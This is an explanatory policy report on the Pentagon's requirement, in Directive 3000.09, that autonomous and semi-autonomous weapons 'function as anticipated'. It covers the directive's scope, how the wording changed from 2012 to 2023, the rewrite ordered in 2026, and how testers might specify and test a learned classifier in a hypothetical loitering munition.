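# The "function as anticipated" standard for autonomous weapons in DoD Directive 3000.09

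## What the directive requires and which weapons it covers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the United States military to have "sufficient confidence" that its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" (paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(a)). This report calls that requirement "the standard". It means that the people who build and test such a weapon need good reason to believe it will do what they expect where it will be used, even while an enemy is trying to fool it with tricks that a real opponent could manage.

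The confidence is supposed to come from rigorous checks of hardware and software, from realistic tests, and from training, doctrine and tactics for the troops who use the weapon. The directive sets no pass mark, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum number of trials.

The same paragraph sets two more requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. It must also be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The Department of Defense defines "failure" broadly, as any loss of intended functionality or inability to perform as designed. Causes include software errors, operator mistakes, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations. The failures of most concern are those that lead to an unintended engagement, meaning the use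 of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. To "minimize" failures is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the directive's 2012 predecessor, writes in his commentary *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that nobody expects zero failures.

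### Internal policy, not a statute

Under the Department of War's current rules, *DoW Instruction 5025.01, DoW Issuances Program* (2026), a directive establishes policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority within the department, while any direction to the public has to go through the Code of Federal Regulations. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and older documents keep their "DoD" titles.) Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the present text of Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, replacing the 2012 version. In 2026 the White House ordered another update, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports.

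The directive binds the military service that buys a weapon and applies to the company that builds it mainly through the contract. The company often has the evidence that testers need. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, therefore instructs test organizations to help shape contract terms that give them access to the developer's training data, models and training methods.

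The Congressional Research Service lists three reporting duties that Congress has imposed by statute. The department must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, notify Congress of any waiver issued under it, and report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The standard remains department policy, which the department can rewrite.

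### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage (use force against) targets without further intervention by an operator. According to Just Security, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and is "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

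A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It can still perform other tasks by itself, such as finding and tracking possible targets, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and homing in. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small attack drone made by the American company AeroVironment, fit this description. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted these drones, but they could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link.

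An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Scharre gives Aegis, the combat system on US Navy ships, as an example. The directive's glossary defines supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon because they select their own targets, even though an operator can interrupt the attack. Commentators often present them instead as a middle category between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons.

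The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on the phrase "specific target group". The Department of Defense defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the 2023 text because it settles how much a weapon may do alone and still count as semi-autonomous.

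The example from here on is an invented *loitering munition*, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. An operator sets the area and launches the munition. An image classifier, which is software trained to sort pictures into categories, searches the camera feed for armored vehicles, and the munition attacks what the classifier finds. Its users accept that it may strike something other than an armored vehicle in at most 1 of 100 engagements. The munition meets the definition of an autonomous weapon because the operator has chosen an area and a class of target, but no particular vehicle or formation.

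The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be unclear. One example in Just Security is a drone swarm sent against a particular tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. An operator selected the formation, but it is uncertain whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they hunted its tanks one by one. Classification also depends on how a weapon is permitted to be used, not only on what it can do. Anduril, an American defense company, markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. By his account, the drones are semi-autonomous in practice, even if they could operate autonomously.

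### What falls outside the directive

The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, and both kinetic force (a blast or an impact) and non-kinetic force (jamming, for instance). Its exclusions are:

- cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone that carries no weapons
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
- mines
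- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The last item is the hardest to apply. The directive clearly does not cover an autonomous supply truck, but according to Just Security, it is unclear how the department's definitions and policy apply to AI agents that gather intelligence and propose courses of action to a commander.

### Testing for every weapon, senior review for some

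The directive imposes two duties that readers often confuse. One is to test every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon within the directive's scope, regardless of how the department acquires the weapon or whether the Secretary's office oversees the tests. The "function as anticipated" standard is part of this duty, so it also applies to a homing missile that pursues only targets its operator selected.

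The senior review is an extra approval by three top Pentagon officials, before formal development and again before fielding. It applies only to autonomous weapons, and not to all of them. As Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the department's own announcement, explains, any weapon system needs extensive testing and reviews, and the directive adds the senior review for autonomous weapons outside its exemptions. Four groups of weapons do not need it:

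- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by firing only at equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

Paragraph 1.2.d.(1) exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, although the Congressional Research Service describes the review as a requirement for both autonomous and semi-autonomous systems covered by the directive. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't apply to the testing requirement, which appears elsewhere in the directive.

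The example munition needs both because none of the exemptions applies. It searches an area for vehicles to attack instead of defending a base or a ship, and it carries an explosive warhead.

### The testing terms

*Verification* is checking that a system meets its specification, and *validation* is checking that it does what its users need. The munition could pass one and fail the other. For example, it would pass verification if its classifier recognized the tanks and tracked troop carriers listed in the specification as reliably as the specification demands. It would still fail validation if the enemy's armored vehicles turned out to be mostly wheeled, because it would then be of little use to the unit that launches it.

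*Developmental testing* takes place while engineers are still designing the weapon, and it measures the weapon mainly against technical requirements. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for it to begin earlier, while officials are still writing the requirements, so that testers can object to any that can't be measured. The guidebook acknowledges that testers have often had little part in that stage.

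In *operational testing*, typical users try the weapon under realistic conditions to find out whether it works for its mission. For cybersecurity trials, for example, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) calls for representative users and an operationally representative environment. The difference between developmental and operational testing is especially important for weapons that use AI. A developmental test may show that the classifier labels 98 percent of a set of pictures correctly, but an operational test is needed to find out what the whole munition hits when a tired soldier launches it in rain.

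### How a learned component works

In the Department of Defense's guidebook, autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine. AI is one way to carry out the task, and some AI consists of rules that programmers wrote by hand, so autonomy does not require machine learning. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software acquires its behavior from data. A part of a weapon built this way, such as the munition's classifier, is a *learned component*.

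Its developers start with many aerial pictures of tanks, troop carriers, trucks, buses, tractors and empty fields. People label each picture with what it shows. The classifier is a neural network, which is a long calculation that turns a picture's brightness values into a probability for each label. The probabilities depend on the network's *parameters*, which are adjustable numbers. There can be millions of them, and they start out random, so the network's first answers are random too.

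Training adjusts the parameters. For each picture the training program looks at the probability p that the network gave to the correct label and computes a penalty, commonly −ln p. A network that gave the correct label a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.11; at 0.1 the penalty is about 2.3. Averaged over n pictures x with labels y, the penalty for a set of parameters θ is

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

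The program then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would lower L, and moves all of them a small step that way:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

Here ∇L collects the slopes of L with respect to each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times.

Developers use a second set of labeled pictures to tune choices such as the size of η, and a third to measure the finished network. The Department of Defense's manual calls these the validation and test datasets, and adds an independent test dataset that the developers never see. "Validation" here means a step in building the model and has little to do with validating a weapon.

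Training the network produces a file of numbers. An engineer can read every number but will not find a rule that a tank has tracks and a gun turret. The network may rely on the turret to identify tanks. It may equally rely on churned mud if most of the tanks in the training pictures stood in mud, since either feature would give a low penalty on those pictures. By contrast, a reviewer can read a hand-written rule that a missile should home on any transmitter between two given frequencies, and work out in advance how the missile will respond to a transmitter it has not encountered before.

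Testers mostly have to run a learned component on examples and infer how it will handle other inputs. The manual describes AI models as commonly having "high but difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on the system around them and on operating conditions, which is a problem under a standard that requires weapons to function as anticipated. Training on the same data can also produce different models on different runs, so test results for one model do not automatically apply to another. The directive requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, but Scharre points out that deep neural networks often have trouble meeting this requirement.

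### Frozen models and models that go on learning

Most of this assumes that training stops. In a *frozen* model, the developers fix the parameters before use and load the same file onto every munition. The classifier then treats a given picture the same way in its hundredth hour of flight as in its first. It can still make errors when conditions change, for instance when there is snow on the ground and it was trained on summer pictures. This mismatch between the conditions in training or testing and those in use is called *distribution shift*.

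A *continually learning* model keeps adjusting its parameters in the field. The Department of Defense's guidebook calls this "dynamic learning" and describes it as not yet widespread. It gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, but it could make the vehicle perform badly the next time it meets brown ground. Such a model may also lose what it learned about rare but important situations because it seldom encounters them. Test results describe the model only as it was when tested, and the version in use a month later will be slightly different.

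Continual learning could help against an enemy who adapts, which the guidebook describes as an advantage over systems that respond predictably. The directive does not prohibit continual learning, but the example munition has a frozen classifier, which changes only when its developers load a new version.

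## How the wording changed from 2012 to 2023, and the rewrite ordered in 2026

Directive 3000.09 has had two main versions, issued in November 2012 and January 2023. President Donald Trump ordered another update in June 2026, but none had appeared publicly by early December, so testers still have to work from the 2023 text.

### The text in force

Trump ordered the update to Directive 3000.09 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of June 5. The Secretary of War had 90 days, until September 3, to issue it, and must review the directive every year. The update is supposed to ensure that the department adopts AI deliberately and in ways that respect the chain of command. It also has to fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster while testing it rigorously. The memorandum contains no new wording for the "function as anticipated" standard.

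Searches of news coverage up to early December found no reissued directive. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. The department has meanwhile moved ahead with autonomous weapons in other ways. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that officials had set deadlines for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The department may have issued an update without publishing it, although it would still have to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days.

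Missing the deadline for the rewrite doesn't cancel the directive's existing text. The White House memorandum rescinds National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI, along with "associated guidance", but it treats Directive 3000.09 as a document to update. The yearly reviews could make the wording less stable. Weapons often take years to develop, so the example munition could enter formal development under one version of the standard and be reviewed for fielding approval under another.

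A different order may allow the department to set the standard aside without rewriting it. Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department wants to remove "blockers" to rapid fielding. In it, he told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The standard is department policy, so it seems the board could waive it, though the memorandum doesn't mention Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, the same under secretary oversees the developmental testing of autonomous weapons.

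A Defense Department official also described the current text inaccurately in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, claiming that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That phrase never appears in department policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision. It is also absent from the 2023 text, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If "in the loop" means that a person approves each attack, an update that adopted the official's version would prohibit the example munition, which selects its target vehicle after launch.

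### The two versions compared

The table compares the 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, including some administrative edits from 2017, with the 2023 version.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| What testing, training and doctrine must achieve | They "will ensure" that weapons meet the requirements | They "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons meet them |
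| The standard | Weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" | The same words, followed by "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Robustness | Minimize failures that could lead to unintended engagements or to loss of control to unauthorized parties | Minimize the probability and consequences of failures |
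| Meaning of "failure" | Loss of intended functionality, or inability to perform as intended or designed | The same, plus a sentence on reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives |
| Software testing after a change | A "regression test", with automated tools whenever feasible | "Best-available DoD means and methods", with automated tools whenever feasible |
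| Monitoring for changes that call for new tests | No requirement | Required |
| Programs that must follow the testing section | No statement about acquisition routes | All, whatever the acquisition route or level of oversight |
| Loss of the communications link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not go on to select new targets | No such rule |
| AI | No mention | Rules on testing, design, ethics and responsibilities |

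Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls the change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" "a softer requirement". It is also one that testers can meet. A munition that hits an armored vehicle in all 200 test attacks could still hit a bus on the next one. Read literally, the 2012 wording required a guarantee that it wouldn't. Under the 2023 wording, testers can stop once the evidence is sufficient, but someone has to decide when that is.

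The 2023 text keeps the old verb in one place, the start of Section 3, where the testing rules still aim "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. This is compatible with the policy paragraph if Section 3 states the purpose of testing and the policy paragraph states what testing has to achieve. That seems the better reading, because "sufficient confidence" recurs in the duties of the officials who oversee testing. In 2012 the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) had to judge whether a weapon had undergone "sufficient" verification, validation and testing. The 2023 text shifts the emphasis from the amount of testing to what it shows, since the director now has to judge whether a weapon has met standards that give sufficient confidence that failures are rare and limited enough.

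The new phrase about countermeasures limits what testers have to anticipate. A test of the munition would be hard to defend if it left out tricks that enemy crews can use, such as covering their vehicles with nets, parking them among trucks or building plywood decoys. But a program can cite the phrase to justify leaving out tricks that no real opponent could carry out. The program must still consider sabotage, since both versions list cyberattacks and supply chain infiltration among the causes of failure.

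The sentence added to the definition of "failure" keeps "minimize" from meaning that a weapon should never attack. The example munition's limit of 1 wrong strike in 100 engagements is one such "acceptable level." The directive requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre expects this to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon has to be.

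A *regression test* checks whether a change to software has broken something that used to work. For the munition, developers could run the old and new classifiers on the same 10,000 pictures and compare the errors. The 2012 directive required this kind of test. Scharre welcomes the flexibility of the 2023 wording because the technology is moving so fast. That flexibility is arguably useful for learned components in particular, because a new classifier can still recognize the familiar tanks in a fixed set of pictures while making new errors on other pictures. Simulations or fresh test flights might reveal those errors. But the old rule was easier to check, because a reviewer could ask whether the team had run a regression test. Now the reviewer has to know which methods are the best available, and the directive doesn't list any.

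Under both versions, testers must also look for new "operating states" after a software change. For the munition, these states might be searching, tracking, diving and breaking off. This suits handwritten control software, but a new learned classifier could send the munition after different vehicles without changing any of the four states. The only other changes testers had to look for in 2012 were in how the weapon moves from one state to another. The 2023 text replaces this with "other relevant changes", which is broad enough to include a change in what the classifier recognizes.

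The rule on lost communications was one of the easiest to test in the 2012 text, because testers could cut the link and watch what the weapon did. The 2023 text removed this specific design rule and leaves the matter to classification. A drone with a mode intended for choosing new targets when it loses contact now counts as an autonomous weapon, not a semi-autonomous one, and it needs the senior review unless an exemption applies.

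### The AI provisions

The 2012 version doesn't mention AI. The Department of Defense added all of the following in 2023:

- Weapons that include AI must undergo developmental and operational testing "to verify and validate that the AI is robust according to design requirements" (paragraph 3.a.(2)).
- Testers must confirm that the autonomy algorithms of these weapons "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data" (3.b).
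- The military services must design weapons with "robust AI", so that the weapons are resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing (2.9.b.(4)).
- The design, development, deployment and use of AI in weapons must be consistent with the department's AI Ethical Principles and with a 2022 plan for putting them into practice (1.2.b, 1.2.f and 2.12.b). In the senior review, officials check the plans for this before formal development, and check deployment and use before fielding (4.1.c.(6) and 4.1.d.(6)).
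- The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the non-AI parts of a weapon, and works with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) on testable requirements for the ethical principles (2.3.c and 2.3.d).
- The CDAO receives a set of duties (2.8) and a seat on the working group that supports the senior review (5.2.d).

Two further conditions for fielding apply to every weapon in the senior review, with or without AI, but they matter most for learned components. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon to correct unintended behavior in good time (4.1.d.(3)(b)). The service must also have a monitoring system that can detect changes in the operating environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures (4.1.d.(2)).

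"Reprogrammed on new input data" describes retraining much better than it describes changing hand-written software, which programmers do by editing its rules. If the enemy started using a wheeled troop carrier that the munition's classifier kept labeling as a truck, the developers would add pictures of the new vehicle to the training data, retrain the classifier and load the new file onto the munitions. Testers can time this process, so the requirement is easy to check if someone sets a time limit, which the word "rapidly" doesn't do. A successful demonstration would show only that the update can happen quickly, and the new classifier would still need its own tests.

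The directive comes closest to addressing distribution shift in its rule on data inputs. A monitoring team would have to notice a change such as the first snowfall before errors accumulated. This is hard with a weapon that destroys itself in use, because the munition would have to send back pictures during its flight, perhaps while the enemy is jamming its radio.

The CDAO, a post that the department created in 2022, has five duties under the directive:

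- to monitor and evaluate AI capabilities and cybersecurity in these weapons and advise the Secretary of Defense
- to help write testable requirements for the ethical principles
- to set policy on how to define requirements for AI-enabled systems so that they are testable and show adherence to the principles
- to issue guidance on testing AI in weapons
- to coordinate the development of common testing tools

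The directive calls for "concrete, testable requirements" for a weapon's non-AI parts in general, but for AI it ties those requirements to the ethical principles. No official has an explicit duty to turn "function as anticipated" into a testable requirement for the munition's classifier, such as a limit on how often it confuses buses with troop carriers.

The five principles date from a 2020 memorandum by the Secretary of Defense and require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" is the most useful to a tester, because it requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses throughout the system's life. The munition's developers would therefore have to write down what the classifier is for before anyone could show that it works. "Governable" requires people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves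 in unintended ways, which testers could check on a flying munition. The other three are harder to turn into a pass or fail result. Under "equitable", for instance, the department promises "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" but doesn't specify how much bias is acceptable.

The directive never uses the term "machine learning", and its glossary spells out the abbreviation "AI" without defining it. The missing definition matters little for the munition's classifier, which is AI on any common definition. It matters more for a missile whose guidance follows elaborate hand-written rules, which some people count as AI and others don't. The robustness and reprogramming tests apply only to weapons "incorporating AI capabilities", so whether a program has to run them could depend on what its managers choose to call AI. The White House's 2026 memorandum adopts a definition of AI from federal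 law, and an updated directive could do the same.

### What "robust AI" means

The glossary refers readers to the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, the 2022 plan for putting the ethical principles into practice, for the meaning of "robust AI". According to Breaking Defense, the department uses the plan to try to turn the principles into evaluation criteria, research priorities and reusable code. The directive itself comes closest to defining the term in its design rule for the services, under which robust AI makes a weapon "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing".

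This requires more than the testing rule, under which the AI has to be robust "according to design requirements", so the result depends on what those requirements contain. If the munition's requirements list rain, dust and camouflage nets but leave out snow, the classifier could pass every robustness test and still fail in snow. In the terms of section 1, it would pass verification but fail validation.

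The White House memorandum defines robustness more broadly, as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Under that definition, testers would have to find out how the munition behaves in snow even if nobody planned to use it there. The definition applies only within the memorandum for now. But the updated directive must be consistent with a policy that all AI in national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", so the broader definition could also be applied in weapons testing.

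The Pathway appears to be still in force, though its position is weak. No order withdrawing it has come to light. A Department of the Air Force web page still describes it as the department's plan for integrating AI responsibly, but the page is undated and may be out of date. In the January 2026 strategy, under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", the Department of War rejects "utopian idealism", ideological "tuning" of models and usage policies that limit lawful military use. It also orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy. That would include the Pathway, although the strategy neither names nor rescinds it. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy counts "responsible AI" among the blockers to eliminate, but the strategy discusses responsible AI in a separate passage and doesn't include it in the list of blockers.

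The White House memorandum doesn't settle the matter either. The Pathway is two years older than National Security Memorandum-25, so it is hard to see it as guidance "associated" with that document. If the department withdraws the Pathway but leaves the directive unchanged, the directive's glossary entry for "robust AI" will refer to a defunct policy.

### How much the revision changed

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, described it to reporters in January 2023 as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. Before the revision, he had called the fundamental approach "sound", CSIS reported. He attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks put more weight on technology, linking the update to "dramatic advances in technology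 happening all around us" in GovCon Wire's *DoD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive*. The explanations are compatible, since the ten-year rule accounts for the date and the advances account for much of the new content.

Horowitz's description is fair for the main definitions and the basic approval process. Scharre, commenting line by line, also finds the essence of the review "largely unchanged". Many of the edits deal with procedure, such as where a service should send an approval request. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the update focused on clarity and transparent governance, after some department leaders had taken the old directive for a de facto barrier to autonomous systems.

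The 2023 changes were more than "minor" for the people who test weapons, who gained duties to test AI for robustness, show that it can be reprogrammed quickly and keep monitoring weapons after fielding. Scharre marks all of these as new and connects the monitoring to the "brittleness" of AI, its tendency to fail when conditions change. A comparison of the two texts shows that the criteria for approving weapons also changed, although Emmons (2023) wrote in *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive* that they had not. For example, the 2023 version requires reviewers to verify before development that the weapon's design and planned use take account of risks to non-targets, which Scharre calls "an important addition".

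Outside critics in 2023 focused on whether the directive restrained autonomous weapons at all, rather than on the quality of the tests. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would give program managers "a green light".

The complaint that the directive neglects learning systems is more relevant to the standard. NOTUS reported in 2026 that the directive "does not cover the use and specific testing protocols" for AI. That is wrong about use, because the 2023 text applies the ethical principles to the use of AI in weapons, but right about testing protocols. The directive doesn't specify how many pictures the munition's testers should use, how different those pictures should be from the training data, or which errors to count.

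Horowitz told NOTUS that the drafters had meant the text to be adaptable to new technologies. The history of the regression test supports this approach, since the department wrote that specific method into the 2012 version and replaced it ten years later. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that an AI policy can be outdated within six months. Details can go into documents that are easier to revise, and the department has since published a manual and a guidebook on testing autonomous and AI-enabled systems. More may follow, because the White House gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, some of which may be classified.

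Much of what the standard requires of a learned component now depends on documents outside the directive. This is a drawback because new leadership can order changes to such guidance without changing the directive, as the Pathway shows. On its face, the duty to notify Congress would not apply if the department relaxed its guidance on testing the munition's classifier.

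## Deciding what is anticipated, and by whom

Directive 3000.09 doesn't define "anticipated", so anyone who has to show that a weapon "functions as anticipated" must first decide whose expectation counts. There are at least four candidates, and they lead to different conclusions about the example munition.

| Reading | What "anticipated" refers to | A violation by the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the design documents require | It dives on a target although the classifier's score is below the required minimum |
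| Commander | What the commander and operator expect at launch | It attacks a burnt-out tank that the operator assumed it would ignore |
| Prediction | What testers forecast before a trial | Testers forecast 95 to 99 hits in 100 attacks in rain, and it scores 88 |
| Rate | A stated frequency of success and error | It strikes something other than an armored vehicle in more than 1 of 100 engagements |

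### Testing the four readings

The specification reading has the most direct support in the text. AI in weapons must be robust "according to design requirements" (paragraph 3.a.(2)), and the Department of Defense counts an inability to perform "as intended or designed" as a failure. A specification is also convenient because testers can check the weapon's behavior against a document.

A weapon can meet its specification and still surprise the people using it. Suppose a munition is specified to attack any armored vehicle in its search area, and it destroys a friendly tank that drives in. The classifier correctly identified an armored vehicle, but nobody intended that tank as a target, so the strike was an unintended engagement. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems traces this kind of problem to assumptions that plans for using a weapon leave unstated because human operators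 can infer them. The designers of an autonomous weapon have to write these assumptions down.

Other parts of the directive favor the commander reading. The definition of an unintended engagement depends on what "commanders or operators did not intend", and a failure can be an "actual or perceived" loss of function. The policy paragraph also lists training among the measures that provide sufficient confidence. Training does not change the munition's software, but it changes how operators use the weapon and what they expect from it. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems from section 1, requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. For the munition, testers could give operators 20 written scenarios,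 ask what it will do in each, and then fly the scenarios.

Expectations alone are a poor standard because they vary so much between people. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes well-studied tendencies to trust automation too much and too little. An operator who trusts the munition too much expects no wrong strikes and would call it a failure after one, while an operator who has watched it hit buses in training expects it to hit buses. If the operator's expectations set the standard, those strikes don't violate it in the second case.

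A commander's intent is also too general to settle most details. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which defines intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". An order to stop enemy armor from crossing a river by dawn would fit that definition but wouldn't specify whether the munition should attack a tank parked beside a clinic. Intent also differs from anticipation, because a commander who accepts the munition's error limit anticipates that some strikes will go wrong without intending them to.

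The prediction reading rests on Section 3 of the directive, which requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The manual defines emergent behavior as unexpected, unprogrammed behavior that arises from interactions within a system. For example, two munitions circling the same area might both dive on one vehicle and leave the rest of a column alone. Testers can call this unanticipated only if they have first worked out what they anticipate. In 2012 the Department of Defense linked emergent behavior to "the effects of complex operational environments". The 2023 text omits that phrase, so the analysis has to cover surprises from any source.

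A prediction written after the results are known cannot be proved wrong by them. If the munition scores 88 in the rain and the team then writes that it anticipated weaker performance in rain, the weapon passes. A useful prediction is dated before the test and gives a range narrow enough that the results could fall outside it. Under the manual, officials define performance metrics for an AI model while setting the requirements, and developers may repeat training until the model meets them.

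The guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives officials some room to revise those numbers later. They may accept a shortfall on one requirement in return for better results on another, provided the mission still succeeds. That trade could make sense for a munition that misses a few more tanks but hits fewer trucks. However, officials should record it as a changed requirement, because calling the new numbers "anticipated" would hide the change.

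The rate reading fits the directive's phrases "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements. It also suits learned components, which make occasional errors that nobody can predict individually. A single wrong strike doesn't disprove a claimed error rate of at most 1 in 100, but supporting that claim takes many trials (see section 5 for the number).

The standard's weakness is that people can anticipate an error rate that nobody should accept. If the developer states that the munition will strike the wrong thing 30 times in 100, and the tests confirm it, the munition functions as anticipated. The directive's separate requirement to keep unintended engagements to an acceptable level has to rule out such a munition. In the senior review, officials also check that the test plans set a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement".

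Neither passage contains a number, so a program has to set its own limit on harm as well as its limit on error. It needs both because hitting an empty truck and hitting a full bus each add one to a count of wrong strikes.

The four readings are most useful in combination. A program can state the anticipated behavior as a set of rates in a specification dated before the tests, teach it to the operators, and add a limit on harm. This procedure avoids the main weakness of each reading, though the directive does not require it.

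### Specifying a learned component

The specification reading is also hard to apply to the munition's classifier, because the classifier is learned and a reviewer can't trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. A reviewer can do this for AI that follows hand-written rules. The Department of Defense sees no special problem with that kind of AI, since it is "just software" and standard testing methods apply.

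Developers choose machine learning for tasks where nobody can write the full rule. A rule for recognizing tanks might begin with a turret, a gun and tracks. It would then need exceptions for tanks seen from behind, in tall grass or under nets, all expressed in terms of pixel brightness. Collecting pictures of tanks is much easier, and the training data then serve as part of the specification.

If the munition's written specification doesn't mention armored bulldozers, someone labeling a training picture of one has to choose between "armored vehicle" and "other". That choice helps determine whether the munition attacks armored bulldozers, possibly without approval from any commander or engineer. The pictures also contain coincidences, such as the mud around the tanks in section 1, and they don't show how to classify vehicles that don't appear in them. Checking the network against its own training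 pictures would be circular, because a network can match those pictures almost perfectly and still fail on new ones.

One partial remedy is to review the data as part of the specification. The Department of Defense requires test strategies to include "data cards", documents that explain how a dataset was made, including its sources and labeling methods. A reviewer could use one to look for the bulldozer decision. With many thousands of pictures, though, the reviewer can check only the labeling rules and a sample of the labels.

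Writing more detailed rules for the behavior doesn't solve the problem either. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, requirements for hardware, power and communications are manageable, but those for autonomous behavior are "often not tractable". The guidebook gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. If they write that the arm must not touch objects, they contradict the requirement to grasp the tool. If they list the objects to avoid, the list will omit something that later turns up in the workspace. If they drop the requirement as untestable, the designer no longer knows what the arm should do.

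A buyer can still set requirements on outcomes within a stated range of conditions, called an operating envelope, without specifying how the weapon achieves them. The same guidebook recommends concentrating on what the system should do, not how. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems treats AI as a design choice that shouldn't appear in the requirements for a new capability. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody can write the rule for recognizing a tank, because testers can measure whether the munition hits armored vehicles and spares other things at the stated rates.

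The reply is right about the form requirements should take, but outcomes need careful wording too. Requiring the munition to recognize targets "as well as a human" would be ambiguous. The Department of Defense warns that such comparisons could refer to the best human or the average one, and to peak or typical performance.

Even with outcome requirements, someone still has to specify the envelope. People describe it in words such as "daylight" and "light rain", but the classifier responds to patterns in images. Small changes in conditions can produce large changes in its results, so it may perform very differently in two scenes that both count as light rain. Designers also can't list in advance every situation the weapon will meet, and the directive doesn't exempt the ones they miss. It lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, so a program also needs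 to state what the weapon does when it meets one.

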